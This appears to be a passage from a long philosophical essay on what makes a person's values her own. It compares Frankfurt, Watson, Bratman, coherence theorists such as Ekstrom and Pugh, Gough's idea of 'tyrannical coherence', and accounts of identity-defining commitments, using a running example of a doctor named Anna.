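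A satisfied person needn't be pleased with herself. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) describes identification as largely the default and allows that people can consent to their motives "in weary resignation". According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Frankfurt also holds that a person can identify with a desire she considers trivial or doesn't approve of.

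This may make identification too easy. After years of night shifts, Anna might be too tired to want anything about herself to change. Her loyalty would then count as her own, even if she would have questioned it after a holiday. Peeters also considers satisfaction too weak, and argues that it conflicts with Frankfurt's view that persons are active. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* suggests that critics often overlook Frankfurt's aim of avoiding passivity in how people care about things. But weary resignation is hard to reconcile with that aim. Frankfurt says in his lectures that what counts is our "current effort to define and to manage ourselves", and someone who is resigned makes little effort.

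Frankfurt's focus on the present also means that the origin of a motive doesn't matter. The encyclopedia entry objects that a hypnotist could have implanted a person's second-order desires. Watson makes a similar point about the citizens of *Brave New World*, whose society conditions them to want the lives they have, and he concedes that it counts equally against his own theory. Frankfurt answers that people take responsibility for their traits by identifying with them, whether or not they caused those traits. That seems right about ordinary upbringing. Nobody chooses all the influences on them, and a value Anna picked up on the wards could still become hers. Frankfurt's answer is harder to accept for hypnosis.

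### What a person judges worthwhile

In his lectures, Frankfurt also explains how identification affects a decision. He says that merely having a desire gives a person the problem of whether to accept it, not a reason to satisfy it. Frankfurt imagines a father who suddenly feels a desire to kill the son he loves. The father doesn't identify with this desire, so he has no reason to act on it, not even a weak one that his love outweighs. He gives the desire no place in his priorities, so in Levi's terms it puts no limit on how he may rank his options.

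Watson had reached a similar conclusion in 1975 without relying on higher-order desires. His examples include a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and the squash player whom Smith later borrowed. Neither sees anything good in what they feel like doing. Watson concludes that desiring something is different from valuing it, because valuing it involves thinking it good.

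A person can also persistently desire something without valuing it. Watson imagines a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil, and contrasts him with someone who has decided that celibacy would be the most fulfilling life for him. The second man still sees some value in sex, so he thinks he gives something up by abstaining, while the first thinks he loses nothing.

According to Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would describe, when calm and not deceiving herself, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. These values, together with her factual beliefs, yield judgements about what she should do, all things considered. Watson calls the considerations behind these judgements her valuational system, and the considerations that actually move her to act her motivational system. The two systems overlap a great deal, since valuing something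 involves wanting it, but they can differ. A kleptomaniac's urge to steal, for example, moves him regardless of what he judges worthwhile.

Watson describes the valuational system as the agent's standpoint. Anna can question her judgement that honesty matters, but only by relying on other judgements, such as that the truth sometimes does more harm than good. She could give up any one of her values in this way, but not all of them at once, because she would have no standpoint left from which to reject them. So Watson avoids the regress. Anna's values don't need the backing of a higher attitude, because together they make up the point of view from which she assesses everything else.

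Watson also thinks that Frankfurt misdescribes how people deliberate. Anna asks whether the conference is worth missing the birthday for, and seldom asks which of her desires she wants to be moved by. If she decides that it is worth it, she will also want to be moved by her desire to go, but this second-order volition comes from her judgement about the conference.

Anna can use this account to test whether loyalty is one of her values. Watson points out that upbringing can leave people with attitudes that resemble values, such as an aversion to divorce in someone who sees no justification for staying married. If Anna thinks calmly and sees no reason to hide a colleague's error, her reluctance to speak up is an attitude of this kind, however guilty she would feel about speaking up. If she still thinks that colleagues owe each other some protection, loyalty is one of her values, wherever she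 acquired it.

Calm judgement may be a less reliable test than Watson hoped. He acknowledges that a desire can colour someone's evaluations while it lasts, and that it is something of a fiction that most people have a well-articulated conception of the good. Waiting for the desire to pass would help with the first problem. But even when Anna is calm, her judgement may reflect the decision she is already leaning towards, as the students' opinions did in Holyoak and Simon's libel case.

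People also sometimes stand behind actions they do not judge best, as Watson later conceded. In a remark quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he says that someone may find an action fun or thrilling without thinking it best. A climber with two small children might judge that he ought to give up the mountains, yet keep climbing without feeling that an alien force drives him. Even if the climber also values the thrill, as Watson could say, he ranks it below his children's security, so his ranking can't explain why he is fully behind the climb.

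### Policies that organise a life

Value judgements can also leave open what to do. Sartre's young man may judge neither staying with his mother nor joining the Free French to be better, but he still has to choose. Bratman thinks people can settle such questions by adopting plans and policies.

In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, Bratman (2000) starts from the observation that adults reflect on their motives, make plans, and see themselves as persisting through projects they begin, develop and complete. A policy is a general intention that covers recurring situations, such as an intention not to answer email at dinner. The policies that matter for identification are about what to treat as a reason in deliberation and how much weight to give it.

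Anna might, for example, have a policy of giving her envy of a colleague no weight when she writes references. She would still feel the envy, but she would not identify with it. On this account, she identifies with a motive if she has a policy of treating it as a reason, does treat it as one, and has no conflicting policy about what to treat as a reason.

Bratman has to explain why a policy should represent where Anna stands if a second-order desire doesn't. He draws on theories of personal identity in the tradition of John Locke, which hold that psychological connections make someone the same person over time. Plans create many such connections. When Anna books a train in March for a conference in June, her intention refers forward to the trip, and in June she boards the train because of what she decided in March. A policy about weights can connect her decisions across decades. It has authority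 because it helps create the connections that make her the same person over time, so she doesn't need a further attitude endorsing it.

Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, returns to Sartre's young man. Suppose he decides to stay with his mother, then changes his mind and leaves to fight, believing all along that the two values can't be compared. Each choice fits something he values, so he governs himself each time. But the switch breaks the connection between his earlier plan and what he does now, so he governs himself less fully over time than he would have by staying. Bratman accepts some changes of plan. If a law student learns something that gives her conclusive reason to move from criminal law to tort law, refusing would just be stubborn, and by moving she keeps her larger plan of earning the degree.

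Like Levi, Bratman thinks the young man needn't judge either option better. But Bratman adds that the choice affects what would count as the young man governing his own life afterwards. Similarly, Anna might think that research and family life are too different to rank, and still make it her policy to put birthdays before conferences, without claiming that birthdays matter more. Another doctor with the same value judgements could reasonably adopt the opposite policy.

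Bratman considers the objection that a plan might need to keep a matter settled only while the agent thinks the reasons strongly favour it, which the young man never thought. He replies by comparing one person's plans with shared action. When two people carry a piano upstairs together, each intends that they do it partly through the other's intention and in a way that fits the other's plans. Similarly, Anna's intention in March relies on her having a matching intention in June, and in June she intends to follow through on her plan, so in a sense she acts together with herself. Bratman grants that the parallel is only partial, because nothing Anna does in June can affect what she did in March. The parallel helps explain why people value continuity in their plans, but someone who likes changing course could accept it and still deny that she has lost anything important.

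In *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, Hinchman (2017) argues that a person can have stable intentions without the resulting action being attributable to him. Hinchman's example is an unwilling addict who plans. Such an addict might know his craving will win, and so set money aside and arrange to meet his dealer every Friday. His plans organise his weeks, but he doesn't stand behind taking the drug. Bratman could answer that the addict plans around his craving without having a policy of treating it as a reason. This is a fair reply, but it means that organising a life is not enough to give an attitude authority.

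Anna's loyalty is a harder case for Bratman. She may have followed a policy of protecting colleagues for twenty years, and it may have shaped whom she trusts and who trusts her. If no other policy opposes it, Bratman's account implies that she identifies with it, even though she doubts whether it is hers. He could reply that serious doubts are the beginning of a rival policy, but Anna can doubt the old policy for a long time without having another to replace it.

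### Three verdicts on the conference

Suppose Anna skips the conference and stays home for her daughter's birthday. She judges this best, she wants love for her daughter to motivate her, and her policy is to put birthdays first. All three accounts imply that she identifies with her choice. Their implications differ when her judgement, second-order volitions and policies don't match.

She might judge that she should stay home, but go to the conference anyway because she loves the work. She wants this love to move her and feels no inner resistance, although she still has her policy about birthdays.

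Or she might judge that she should go, but stay home out of guilt, because her own mother never missed a birthday. She has no policy of giving this guilt any weight, but she long ago resigned herself to being the sort of person who acts on it.

Or she might be unable to judge either option better, and stay home because of her policy. She is ambivalent, since part of her wants her love for her daughter to determine what she does and part of her wants her research to.

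| What Anna does | Frankfurt | Watson in 1975 | Bratman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes out of love for her work, against her judgement and her policy | She stands behind it | She doesn't, because she judges it worse | She doesn't, because it goes against her policy |
| Stays out of guilt, against her judgement | She stands behind it, because she accepts the guilt | She doesn't, because she judges it worse | She doesn't, because no policy gives the guilt weight |
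| Stays because of her policy, with no judgement either way | She doesn't fully, because her will is divided | Her values support either choice | She stands behind it |

Anna's cheerful trip to the conference is like the climber's case, and Frankfurt's verdict seems the most natural. Bratman could say she has made an exception to her policy. But if every breach she is happy with counts as an exception, her policy no longer helps explain what she identifies with.

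Frankfurt's account does worse when she stays home out of guilt. Most people would say that she gave in to the guilt, even if she is used to it. Frankfurt could insist that she hasn't fully resigned herself to the guilt as long as she judges that she should go. But he separates accepting a motive from approving of it, so her judgement alone doesn't show that she rejects the guilt.

Bratman's account is most convincing when Anna stays home with mixed feelings. Parents often keep to such policies without being wholehearted, and still regard the choice as their own. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt's later work treats wholeheartedness as desirable in itself, apart from questions of freedom and responsibility. If wholeheartedness is an ideal in this sense, Anna can fall short of it and her decision can still be her own. Other critics doubt that it is an ideal at all.

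Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman disagree partly because they think people identify with different kinds of thing. For Frankfurt, it is a single motive. Anna could identify with her love of research and disown her loyalty whether or not the two are connected, whereas on a coherence theory it would matter how each fits with her other values. For Watson, it is a set of judgements. These needn't all support one another, and he allows for conflicts that a person can never resolve, although he suspects that someone whose judgements are too deeply split has no standpoint at all. For Bratman, it is a policy, which may be about how two values compare rather than either one alone. Anna can identify with her policy of putting birthdays before conferences even in a week when she would much rather be at the conference.

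## Whether fitting with one's other values makes a value one's own

Anna may have protected her colleagues for twenty years and still not know whether loyalty is her own value or a habit she picked up on the wards. She could try to find out by asking whether the rest of what she values and believes supports it. On a coherence theory, that support makes the value her own. Laura Ekstrom proposed such a theory in *A coherence theory of autonomy* (1993). She modelled it on Keith Lehrer's coherence theory of knowledge, according to the abstract of her dissertation, *Freedom, Coherence, and the Self* (1993).

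### Ekstrom's character system

Pugh (2020) explains in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics* that Ekstrom uses "preference" to mean a desire for some other desire to move you to act, formed in the light of what you think is good. Frankfurt's second-order volitions are similar, except that you can form them on a whim. The evaluation behind a preference may be unconscious, but you must actually have made it at some point. Anna has such a preference if she thinks it is good to be there for birthdays and therefore wants love for her daughter to move her.

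People also have "acceptances", which are beliefs they form based on what they think is true. A person's character system at a given time consists of the preferences and acceptances she has then. Anna's includes her preference for being moved by honesty and her belief that patients decide badly when doctors hide things from them.

Suppose her preference for staying home competes with a preference for going to the conference. The preference for staying home coheres with her character system if, given everything else in the system, she finds staying home more valuable than going. It also coheres if she can add something to staying home that makup for the difference in value. For example, staying home while a colleague presents her results might be as valuable to her as going, in which case her wish for the colleague to present them neutralises the competing preference. Ekstrom calls a preference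 that coheres "personally authorized". Someone who acts on such a preference acts autonomously, meaning she governs herself.

Pugh points out an ambiguity in the idea that one desire is more valuable to prefer than another. If someone threatened to torture you unless you wanted to do something repulsive, having that desire would be useful, but the act would be no better. He takes Ekstrom to mean the value of what the person desires. Otherwise a large enough threat or bribe could make almost any desire count as the person's own.

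Evanston (2023), in *Perpetual Openness*, explains that for Ekstrom the self is a person's character together with her ability to reshape it. The "most true or central" self is the part of her character that coheres. Ekstrom singles out this part because its elements support one another and so tend to last, because the person can defend them when challenged, and because she can act on them without inner conflict, which makes her "comfortable owning" them. These features are good signs that a value is central to someone's life, but they are weaker evidence that it is her own, because a value she acquired through deception could have all three.

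John Christman objected to Frankfurt that the chain of higher-order desires must end in one that isn't itself the agent's own. Ekstrom can reply that her theory has no last desire, since it is meant to stop the regress without one. Anna's concern for patients' health and her beliefs about how they make decisions support her honesty. If someone asks why that concern is hers, she can point to other things she values, including honesty.

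But this reply implies that values can become Anna's own through their relations to one another, even if none of them would be hers without the others. Similarly, three unreliable witnesses may together be convincing if they tell the same story, but only if they haven't conferred. People's values, however, do influence one another. The students who judged the libel case changed their views on separate points until most of those views favoured one side. Coherence produced this way adds little support to any single view.

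### Pugh's modifications

Pugh defends Ekstrom's theory with two main changes. The first concerns what he sees as an asymmetry between practical rationality (what to do) and theoretical rationality (what to believe). In Ekstrom's theory, a person's beliefs about what is good must support her preference, but those beliefs need only fit her own conception of what is true, so she could hold them for no reason at all.

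Pugh's example is a severely depressed person who wants to die because he believes that his life is worthless. He can't give any cogent reason for this belief, and he keeps it despite evidence that other people care about him. His desire fits what he accepts, so Ekstrom's theory could count it as autonomous. Pugh therefore requires acceptances to be theoretically rational. A false belief can meet this condition, because the condition concerns how someone holds the belief. Pugh does not claim that a wish to die is always irrational.

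The same problem could arise for Anna if she believed that patients never want to hear about errors, even though several had told her the opposite and she had explained away what each of them said. A preference for silence would cohere with her belief, but on Pugh's version it would not be autonomous. That seems right as a judgment of how well Anna governs herself. It is less clear that the preference isn't her own, since people can be very attached to views they hold against the evidence. Pugh's condition also depends on how her belief relates to the evidence, so coherence with her other attitudes is no longer enough.

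The second change lets a choice count as autonomous even if the person judges it slightly worse than the alternative. Pugh imagines Jim, who values both a medical career and time with his family. Jim judges that family time is slightly more valuable, but pursues medicine anyway. On Ekstrom's theory, he isn't autonomous, because his preference for medicine loses to his preference for family time. Pugh thinks Jim's choice is autonomous as long as he has sufficient reason for it, although he would be more autonomous if he followed his judgement.

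This helps with two of Anna's choices about the conference. When she goes because she loves the work, despite judging that she should stay home, she still sees plenty of value in going, so Pugh can count the choice as her own. When she stays home out of guilt, she sees nothing good in being moved by guilt, so he can say the guilt isn't hers. Watson's 1975 theory had trouble with her choice to go, and Frankfurt had trouble with the guilt.

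Pugh also explains how a person's character can change and still be her own. He compares this to Otto Neurath's image of sailors rebuilding their raft at sea, a few planks at a time. New values must fit with enough of the old ones. Pugh thinks that if a person replaced all her values at once, she would break the continuity of her identity.

### Making sense to oneself

J. David Velleman has a different way of stopping the regress. As Pugh summarises his argument, nothing that a person can step back from and assess could play the role of the agent, because something else would then be doing the assessing. The agent must be "always behind, and never in front of, the lens of critical reflection". Velleman first held that the motive to act for reasons plays this role, and later that an inclination to understand oneself does.

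People usually want their actions to make sense to them, as going to the kitchen makes sense to someone who is thirsty. If Anna finds herself in a storeroom and can't remember why she came, she will probably stop until she remembers. When she has a choice to make, her desires give her possible explanations for her options, and she leans towards one she could explain because she wants her actions to make sense. For example, staying home makes sense if she loves her daughter and has promised to be there. On this view, coherent values would be useful because they make a person easier to understand.

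Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, adds that people's pictures of themselves are partly self-fulfilling. Thinking of yourself as shy, or as interested in jazz, can help make you so. Anna's picture of herself as an honest doctor may similarly be one reason she tells patients about errors.

If Anna questions her wish to understand herself, she is already trying to understand something about herself, so she can't easily distance herself from that wish. But Pugh doubts that all agents have it. He also sees no need for a motive that is beyond criticism, because values that support one another could represent the agent even if she can question each of them. He objects, too, that an explanation of an action need not justify it. A person has a reason to avoid agony whether or not she wants her actions to be intelligible.

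A bigger difficulty for identification is that people can fully understand their motives and still reject them. Frankfurt's unwilling addict knows why he takes the drug. If he has relapsed ten times, an eleventh relapse may make more sense to him than stopping would. Velleman could reply that a good explanation must take account of everything the addict knows about himself, including his wish to stop. But it would also have to take account of how often he has relapsed despite that wish.

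In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, the philosopher Suzy Killmister discusses a related condition that she calls "authentic alienation". As Pugh describes it, a person considers one of her motives irrational but acts on it because she thinks it reflects her true self. Killmister argues that such a person endorses her motive in one way but not in another. The person does what she thinks she has most reason to do, but part of what she takes to be her true self seems unreasonable to her.

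Pugh replies that this depends on what a true self is. If people create their true selves out of what they value, a motive that someone considers irrational can't be part of her true self. If the true self is instead a hidden essence that people discover, it could include such a motive, but she would still need a reason to live by it. Anna might say of her guilt about birthdays, "That's just who I am." That may be accurate, but it doesn't show that she should act on the guilt.

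Self-understanding may explain control better than it explains ownership. In *Self to Self*, Velleman distinguishes autonomy from authenticity using the psychoanalyst D. W. Winnicott's example of a man with a "False Self", who laughs at what he thinks he is supposed to find funny and shows concern for what he thinks he is supposed to care about. Velleman thinks this man has, if anything, too much self-control, but that the motives he displays aren't really his.

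### Manipulation and oppression

Alfred Mele's story of Ann and Beth is often used as an objection to coherence theories. Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher. Her colleague Beth has other interests, so the dean has brainwashers secretly change Beth's values until she is psychologically identical to Ann. Ann's and Beth's values are now equally coherent. If coherence makes values a person's own, then Beth's new values are as much her own as Ann's are. Many people find this hard to believe.

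Some philosophers conclude that whether a value is one's own depends partly on its history. In *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, Hyun (1999) argues that higher-order desires can themselves come from indoctrination, and requires authentic values to have a history free of coercion and manipulation. In Mele's theory, as Pugh describes it, it counts against a value being a person's own if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her control over her mental life and she can't practically get rid of it. But children acquire many lasting values before they can assess them. If that counts as bypassing their control, few adults have many values of their own.

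Pugh accepts that Beth is autonomous. He imagines that she later needs an operation that would prevent paralysis but slightly reduce her intelligence. She would have agreed to it before the manipulation, but now she cares only about philosophy and refuses. Pugh thinks doctors should treat her refusal as an autonomous decision. He suggests that she may not be accountable for what she does with her new values, in the sense of deserving punishment, even though her actions express those values.

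He is right that the dean can have wronged Beth even if her values are now her own. But his conclusion that they are already her own seems to conflict with his reasons for giving coherent values authority. He says that such values represent the person because they are relatively stable and extend over time. On the day after the manipulation, Beth's new values have lasted one day, and she acquired them in the kind of wholesale change that his comparison with the raft rules out. He could more naturally say that the values become hers gradually, as she lives by them and has opportunities to revise them.

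Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, instead proposes that preferences are authentic if they have no covert explanation, meaning one that the person is necessarily unaware of. This test is easier to satisfy than one that requires an ideal upbringing. Anna can learn that she picked up her loyalty as a junior doctor, consider how it happened, and still think that colleagues owe each other support. If her loyalty could survive only while she didn't know where it came from, she would have more reason to doubt it.

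Values can also be coherent because of an oppressive upbringing. Evanston describes a housewife who was raised to believe that women are naturally suited to serving their families. She has lived this way and is happy, which she takes as confirmation of what she was taught. Evanston suggests that a conflict among her values might help her by making her uneasy enough to question them.

The philosopher Thomas Hill describes a deferential wife who wears the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants, and tends not to form values of her own. Knutzen (2020) notes in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* that philosophers disagree about her. Some think she is autonomous because she chooses to defer, and others think her deference is itself a defect in her autonomy. Knutzen argues that theories based only on the structure of a person's attitudes face serious objections, and that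 autonomy depends first on the ability to recognise and respond to genuine reasons.

This ability would help distinguish women who lead similar lives. One might consider other ways of living, listen to her friends' criticisms and still prefer her own life. Another might dismiss every criticism because her husband dislikes it. Their values could be equally coherent, but the first woman seems to have a better claim to call her values her own.

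### When one value rules the rest

In *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* (2025), the philosopher Joe Gough describes another way coherence can mislead, which he calls "tyrannical coherence". The problem is how one of the values now affects the others, not where the values came from.

Gough's main example is anorexia nervosa, although he says that his description doesn't fit all or most cases. A person may choose to lose weight for ordinary reasons and identify with the desire to do so. The desire then becomes so powerful that she revises any attitudes that conflict with it. When she has to face its conflict with her desire to live, she may give up the desire to live. Her attitudes then fit together, and a wish to live, if it returned, would conflict with them.

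Gough reports that Pugh considered a similar case and leaned towards accepting that such a patient's refusal of treatment should carry legal weight. Pugh also considered saying that the patient gives weight loss disproportionate importance because she can't reliably track truths about value. Gough rejects both answers because he wants a test that assesses how people decide, not whether their values are correct. He thinks this patient differs from Beth because the patient's desire is still distorting her other attitudes, whereas the manipulation of Beth is over and her values now interact as harmoniously as Ann's do.

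Gough describes three features of tyrannical states. Fixity means that the state barely responds to anything else the person thinks or feels. Direct motivational force makes it exhausting to resist. Inner influence is the state's power to change the person's other attitudes, which Gough illustrates with his own experience of giving up smoking. He writes that the worst part was how the craving seemed to speak in his own voice, persuading him that one cigarette couldn't hurt or that he would really prefer a shorter life as a smoker.

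Fixity alone is harmless. Gough, for example, expects always to want to smoke, but he can now easily ignore the desire. He thinks fixity is enough to make a state inauthentic when combined with either of the other features. A sudden urge that isn't fixed can also undermine autonomy if it makes someone act before they can reject it.

Gough therefore adds a necessary condition, which he calls "non-tyranny". People are autonomous in making a decision only if they can resist the influence of any given affective state on it. His term "affective state" covers values as well as emotions and desires. People can resist such a state by changing it or by keeping it from affecting what they do. They can meet the condition even if they are unwilling to resist. Gough, for example, is vegan and doesn't expect ever to eat meat, but he could, and he would change his mind if someone proved that animals don't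 suffer.

Anna's love of research could become tyrannical in this way. Suppose it takes up the evenings when she used to sing in a choir, and she decides that she never much liked singing. Then she loses some friends over it and comes to find them dull. When the conference falls on her daughter's birthday, she concludes that birthdays don't matter. Each change makes her values more coherent. Pugh's comparison with rebuilding a raft plank by plank doesn't rule out this result, because she has changed only one value at a time.

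Pugh could reply that his condition of theoretical rationality already covers such cases. If Anna's belief that birthdays don't matter is a rationalisation that no evidence could change, she doesn't hold it rationally. This is a good reply, and it doesn't require judging whether birthdays really matter. But it may not cover every case. Gough thinks a person could understand and use all the relevant information and still be unable to decide against the desire that controls her.

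Non-tyranny itself also faces objections. Most people find it extremely hard to resist their will to live, and Gough accepts that decisions they make because of it are sometimes not autonomous. He argues that this explains why threats undermine autonomy, since someone who betrays a friend at gunpoint may be unable to resist wanting to live. He also accepts that parents who can't help rushing to save a child in danger aren't fully autonomous, but says that autonomy is only one part of a good life.

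This answer is reasonable if autonomy means control over one's decisions. But it shows that non-tyranny can't be a general condition for a value to be one's own. If Anna ran into the road to save her daughter, she might be unable to do otherwise, yet few people would doubt that her love was her own. Her love differs from the tyrannical version of her research partly because it doesn't depend on suppressing everything that conflicts with it, so she can love her daughter and still regret missing the conference.

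Gough's cases suggest that we need to know how a set of values became coherent and what keeps it that way. Anna's research could dominate her life because her friendships, curiosity and concern for patients all support it, or because she has given up whatever didn't. Her values might look the same in either case. The difference would appear when something changed, for example if her daughter became unhappy or her results turned out to be worthless. In the second case, she would explain the news away.

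### Identifying with a whole system

Ekstrom can explain why honesty belongs with the rest of Anna's values. But the whole system has nothing else to cohere with, so something other than coherence must explain why the system is Anna's own.

One possible answer is that the system is Anna's simply because she has it. Watson's view is close to this, since he thought people can't step outside all their values at once. But then coherence plays no part in explaining why the whole system is hers. Ann and Beth have equally coherent systems with the same content, and each system belongs to the woman whose decisions it guides. Similarly, in the formal model of reflective equilibrium, Anna could have ended up with either the candour principle or the colleagues principle, and both results had the same score. If she now lives by candour, the scores don't explain that fact about her.

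Coherence isn't sufficient either. A novelist could invent a doctor whose values fit together much better than her own. She might spend months working out what this doctor would do without coming to hold any of the doctor's values.

Evanston distinguishes between governing from the self and governing the self. Someone governs from the self by acting on the character she already has, and governs the self by deciding what that character will be. Evanston thinks coherence theories explain only how people govern from the self. Someone can use them to judge which new values fit her old ones, but not whether to keep the old ones. Evanston proposes that people should stay open to learning which parts of themselves they have passively accepted, and should treat "Who will I be?" as a question with better and worse answers.

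Other philosophers also look beyond the person's present values. Knutzen appeals to genuine reasons, and Anderson (2003), in *Autonomy and the Authority of Personal Commitments*, appeals to constraints that arise between people. Anderson argues that theories based only on what is inside the person are poorly suited to explain self-betrayal. If Anna gave up honesty and adjusted all her other values to match, her new values might be coherent, and she might see nothing wrong. Colleagues who had relied on her honesty could still say she had betrayed what she stood for.

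Anna could use such standards to criticise her whole system, but they don't determine whether the system is hers. Caligula's values fail almost any independent standard, and they are still his own. Evanston's question differs from the question of ownership, because people can own values they never decided to have and ought to give up.

Suppose Anna is exhausted after a terrible winter on the wards and has become alienated from all her values. She can still list them, explain how they support one another and predict what she will do. She still tells patients the truth, helps her colleagues and goes to the birthday party. But none of it seems to matter to her any more, and she feels as if she were carrying out someone else's instructions.

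Velleman describes what people usually call an identity crisis as a breakdown in a person's picture of himself, which may happen when he can no longer think of himself as having some central concern. He may then say that he doesn't know who he is, although he is still the same person. Anna isn't having this kind of crisis, because her picture of herself is intact and accurate. She understands herself as well as ever, so neither coherence nor intelligibility explains what has gone wrong.

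She might reject her values for a reason, such as thinking that she adopted them all to please her teachers. In that case she presumably values independence, so she isn't alienated from all her values. Coherence theories can explain this case as a conflict between her other values and that one.

If Anna has no such reason, another value that fits with the rest can't be what she lacks, because she could add one and feel just as indifferent to it. Her values no longer give her reasons that she feels are worth acting on. Ekstrom might say that Anna no longer thinks these things good, so she has no preferences in the required sense and nothing left to cohere. But Anna may still judge that honesty is good, as someone can judge a piece of music good without being moved by it. If judgement is enough, Ekstrom's theory counts Anna's values as fully her own; otherwise, the theory needs to include something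 like caring.

Anna probably wouldn't recover by making her values more coherent. She might recover if a patient was visibly relieved to hear the truth and this struck her as important. She might then care again about honesty, and about accuracy in her research, because both protect people who depend on what doctors report. The connections among her values would help her concern spread from one to another, but something would first have to matter to her.

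## Identity-defining commitments and values in conflict

Anna values both singing and her daughter. She could lose her taste for singing and remain much the same person, but if she stopped caring about her daughter, her friends might say they no longer knew her. Both values may fit equally well with her other values, so coherence doesn't explain the difference. Several philosophers have tried to explain what makes some commitments define who a person is.

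### Projects that give a reason to live

Bernard Williams called a person's most important commitments, which give her life much of its meaning, her ground projects. They can include a cause, a piece of work or an attachment to a child. Most desires depend on the assumption that the person will be alive. Anna, for example, wants dinner tonight because she expects to be hungry. But a ground project is part of why she wants to be alive at all. People usually have several, and Williams thought life would lose its meaning only if they lost all or most of them.

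Bernard Williams used the idea of identity-defining commitments to argue against utilitarianism. In one of his best-known examples, George is a chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare but needs work to support his family. An older colleague can get him a job researching such weapons. If George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. Utilitarians seem bound to tell George to accept, because his family would benefit and the research would go more slowly. Williams objected that this treats George's conviction as one preference among everyone's, to be set aside whenever the others outweigh it. He argued that this would cut George's actions off from the convictions he has built his life around, and so attack his integrity.

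A utilitarian can reply that the weapons will kill people whether or not George works on them. Few people would give the same consideration to a man whose ground project is cruelty. Williams's objection is more convincing as an account of what a moral theory requires George to give up than as proof that he may always refuse.

Von Eschenbach (2012), in *Integrity, Commitment, and a Coherent Self*, uses George to connect integrity with coherence. George's opposition to these weapons is tied to his views on how to treat people and what to teach his children. Von Eschenbach thinks people rank the commitments that define them. If George ranks pacifism above chemistry, he can turn the job down, look for other work and still see himself as both a pacifist and a provider.

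Integrity in this sense doesn't require correct moral views. Two politicians who disagree on moral grounds about legalising euthanasia can both have it, as long as each lives by his principles. Von Eschenbach concludes that if weapons research were the only work George could find, George would lack integrity whatever he did, though he might not deserve blame. This seems wrong, because if George refused the job and his family went short of money, many people would say he had kept his integrity, though with terrible consequences. They might still think that he had failed his family.

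### Descriptions under which people value themselves

A practical identity, in Christine Korsgaard's sense, is a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living, such as "mother", "teacher" or "friend". Van Gils (2019), in *On How Practical Identities Form a Successful Guide for Practical Deliberation*, explains how these identities guide decisions. When Anna wants to leave work early, she can step back and ask whether that desire gives her a reason to leave. If she wants to see her daughter in a school play, it does, because she values herself as a mother. If she only wants to avoid a dull meeting, perhaps none of her practical identities supports leaving.

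For Korsgaard, a person's reasons come from her practical identities. Levi's value commitments, by contrast, restrict how a person may rank her options, whatever she thinks of herself. A practical identity is also partly an ideal. Anna can resolve to be a good mother, but only what she does over the following years will make her one.

Most practical identities come from circumstances such as family, nationality and religion, and people can embrace or reject them. Korsgaard thinks some are so deep that losing them can feel as bad as dying, or worse. But as van Gils points out, people don't choose how deep an identity is. He cites Rachel Cohon's example of people who want to become American citizens but can't bring themselves to renounce their original citizenship. Anna might similarly decide that being a loyal colleague gives her no reason to hide an error, and still feel like a traitor when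 she speaks up. Loyalty would then still be part of her identity if depth determines it, but not if endorsement does.

Korsgaard and Williams also disagree about morality. Korsgaard argues that everyone who acts for reasons has one identity they can't shed, their humanity, and that moral obligations rest on it. Williams saw no guarantee that morality and a person's deepest commitments would agree. He thought it could be unreasonable to expect someone to give up, for the sake of impartial morality, what makes her want to go on living.

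### Values a person wants to be held to

In *Identity*, Bilgrami reaches his account by rejecting simpler ones. Valuing one's profession is not enough to make it part of one's identity, because a teacher may find her own professional pride smug. Requiring her to endorse the pride leads to the same regress as Frankfurt's second-order desires. Requiring all her values to cohere avoids the regress but counts too much as part of her identity, since a love of cricket or dessert can cohere with her other values as well as her nationality does. Intensity doesn't pick out the identity-defining values either, because weak-willed people act on intense values they don't endorse.

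Bilgrami proposes that a value defines a person if she wants to keep living by it even if she one day stops holding it. He compares this to Ulysses, who took precautions against the sirens' song before he heard it. Some Islamists in Iran wanted to entrench Islamic values in law and institutions so that they themselves could not easily abandon those values if modern life weakened their faith. Liberals similarly make free speech a constitutional right so that they cannot censor their opponents even if they are later tempted to.

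Bilgrami also compares these values to the central beliefs of a scientific theory, as W. V. Quine describes them. If physicists gave up such a belief, it would be unclear whether they had revised their theory or replaced it. Likewise, if a person gave up one of these values, it would be unclear whether she had changed her mind or become someone else. He still requires the value to cohere with her others, because otherwise her refusal to revise it would be irrational.

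*Notes on Bilgrami's Notion of Identity* (2023) contrasts this outlook with the liberalism of Mill and Rawls, who favoured institutions that let people change their minds. The free speech example weakens the contrast, since liberals can entrench the freedom to change one's mind. A harder question is why Anna's present self should have authority over a later self who has found good reasons to disagree. Wanting to be bound makes sense if she expects to be tempted or corrupted, but less if she expects to learn something.

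Anna's commitments show how the three accounts differ. Suppose her life would lose much of its point without her children or her research. She would want someone to make her look after her children even if she stopped caring about them, but she would want to be free to stop doing research if she lost interest in it. She would also want the hospital to make her disclose errors even if she became cynical, although honesty isn't what makes her glad to be alive.

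| Anna's commitment | Williams: it gives her a reason to live | Korsgaard: she values herself under this description | Bilgrami: she wants to be held to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her children | Yes | Yes, as a mother | Yes |
| Her research | Yes | Yes, as a scientist | No |
| Honesty with patients | No | Yes, as a doctor | Yes |
| Loyalty to colleagues | No | She is unsure | No |

Williams's test picks out what Anna lives for, and Bilgrami's picks out what she would be ashamed to lose. Both are reasonable meanings of "who she is". But Bilgrami's test probably leaves something out, because it would be odd to say that research is no part of Anna's identity when she has given it years of her life. On Williams's and Korsgaard's accounts, both her research and her children define her, and they conflict whenever a conference falls on a child's birthday.

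### Frankfurt on conflicting cares

In his later work, Frankfurt argued that people can't help caring about certain things and can't bring themselves to act against them. His main example is a parent's love for a child. He called these cares volitional necessities, and thought that a conflict between two of them was especially damaging. Agamemnon, the Greek commander, faces such a conflict when he believes he must sacrifice his daughter to the goddess Artemis but, as her father, can't bear to.

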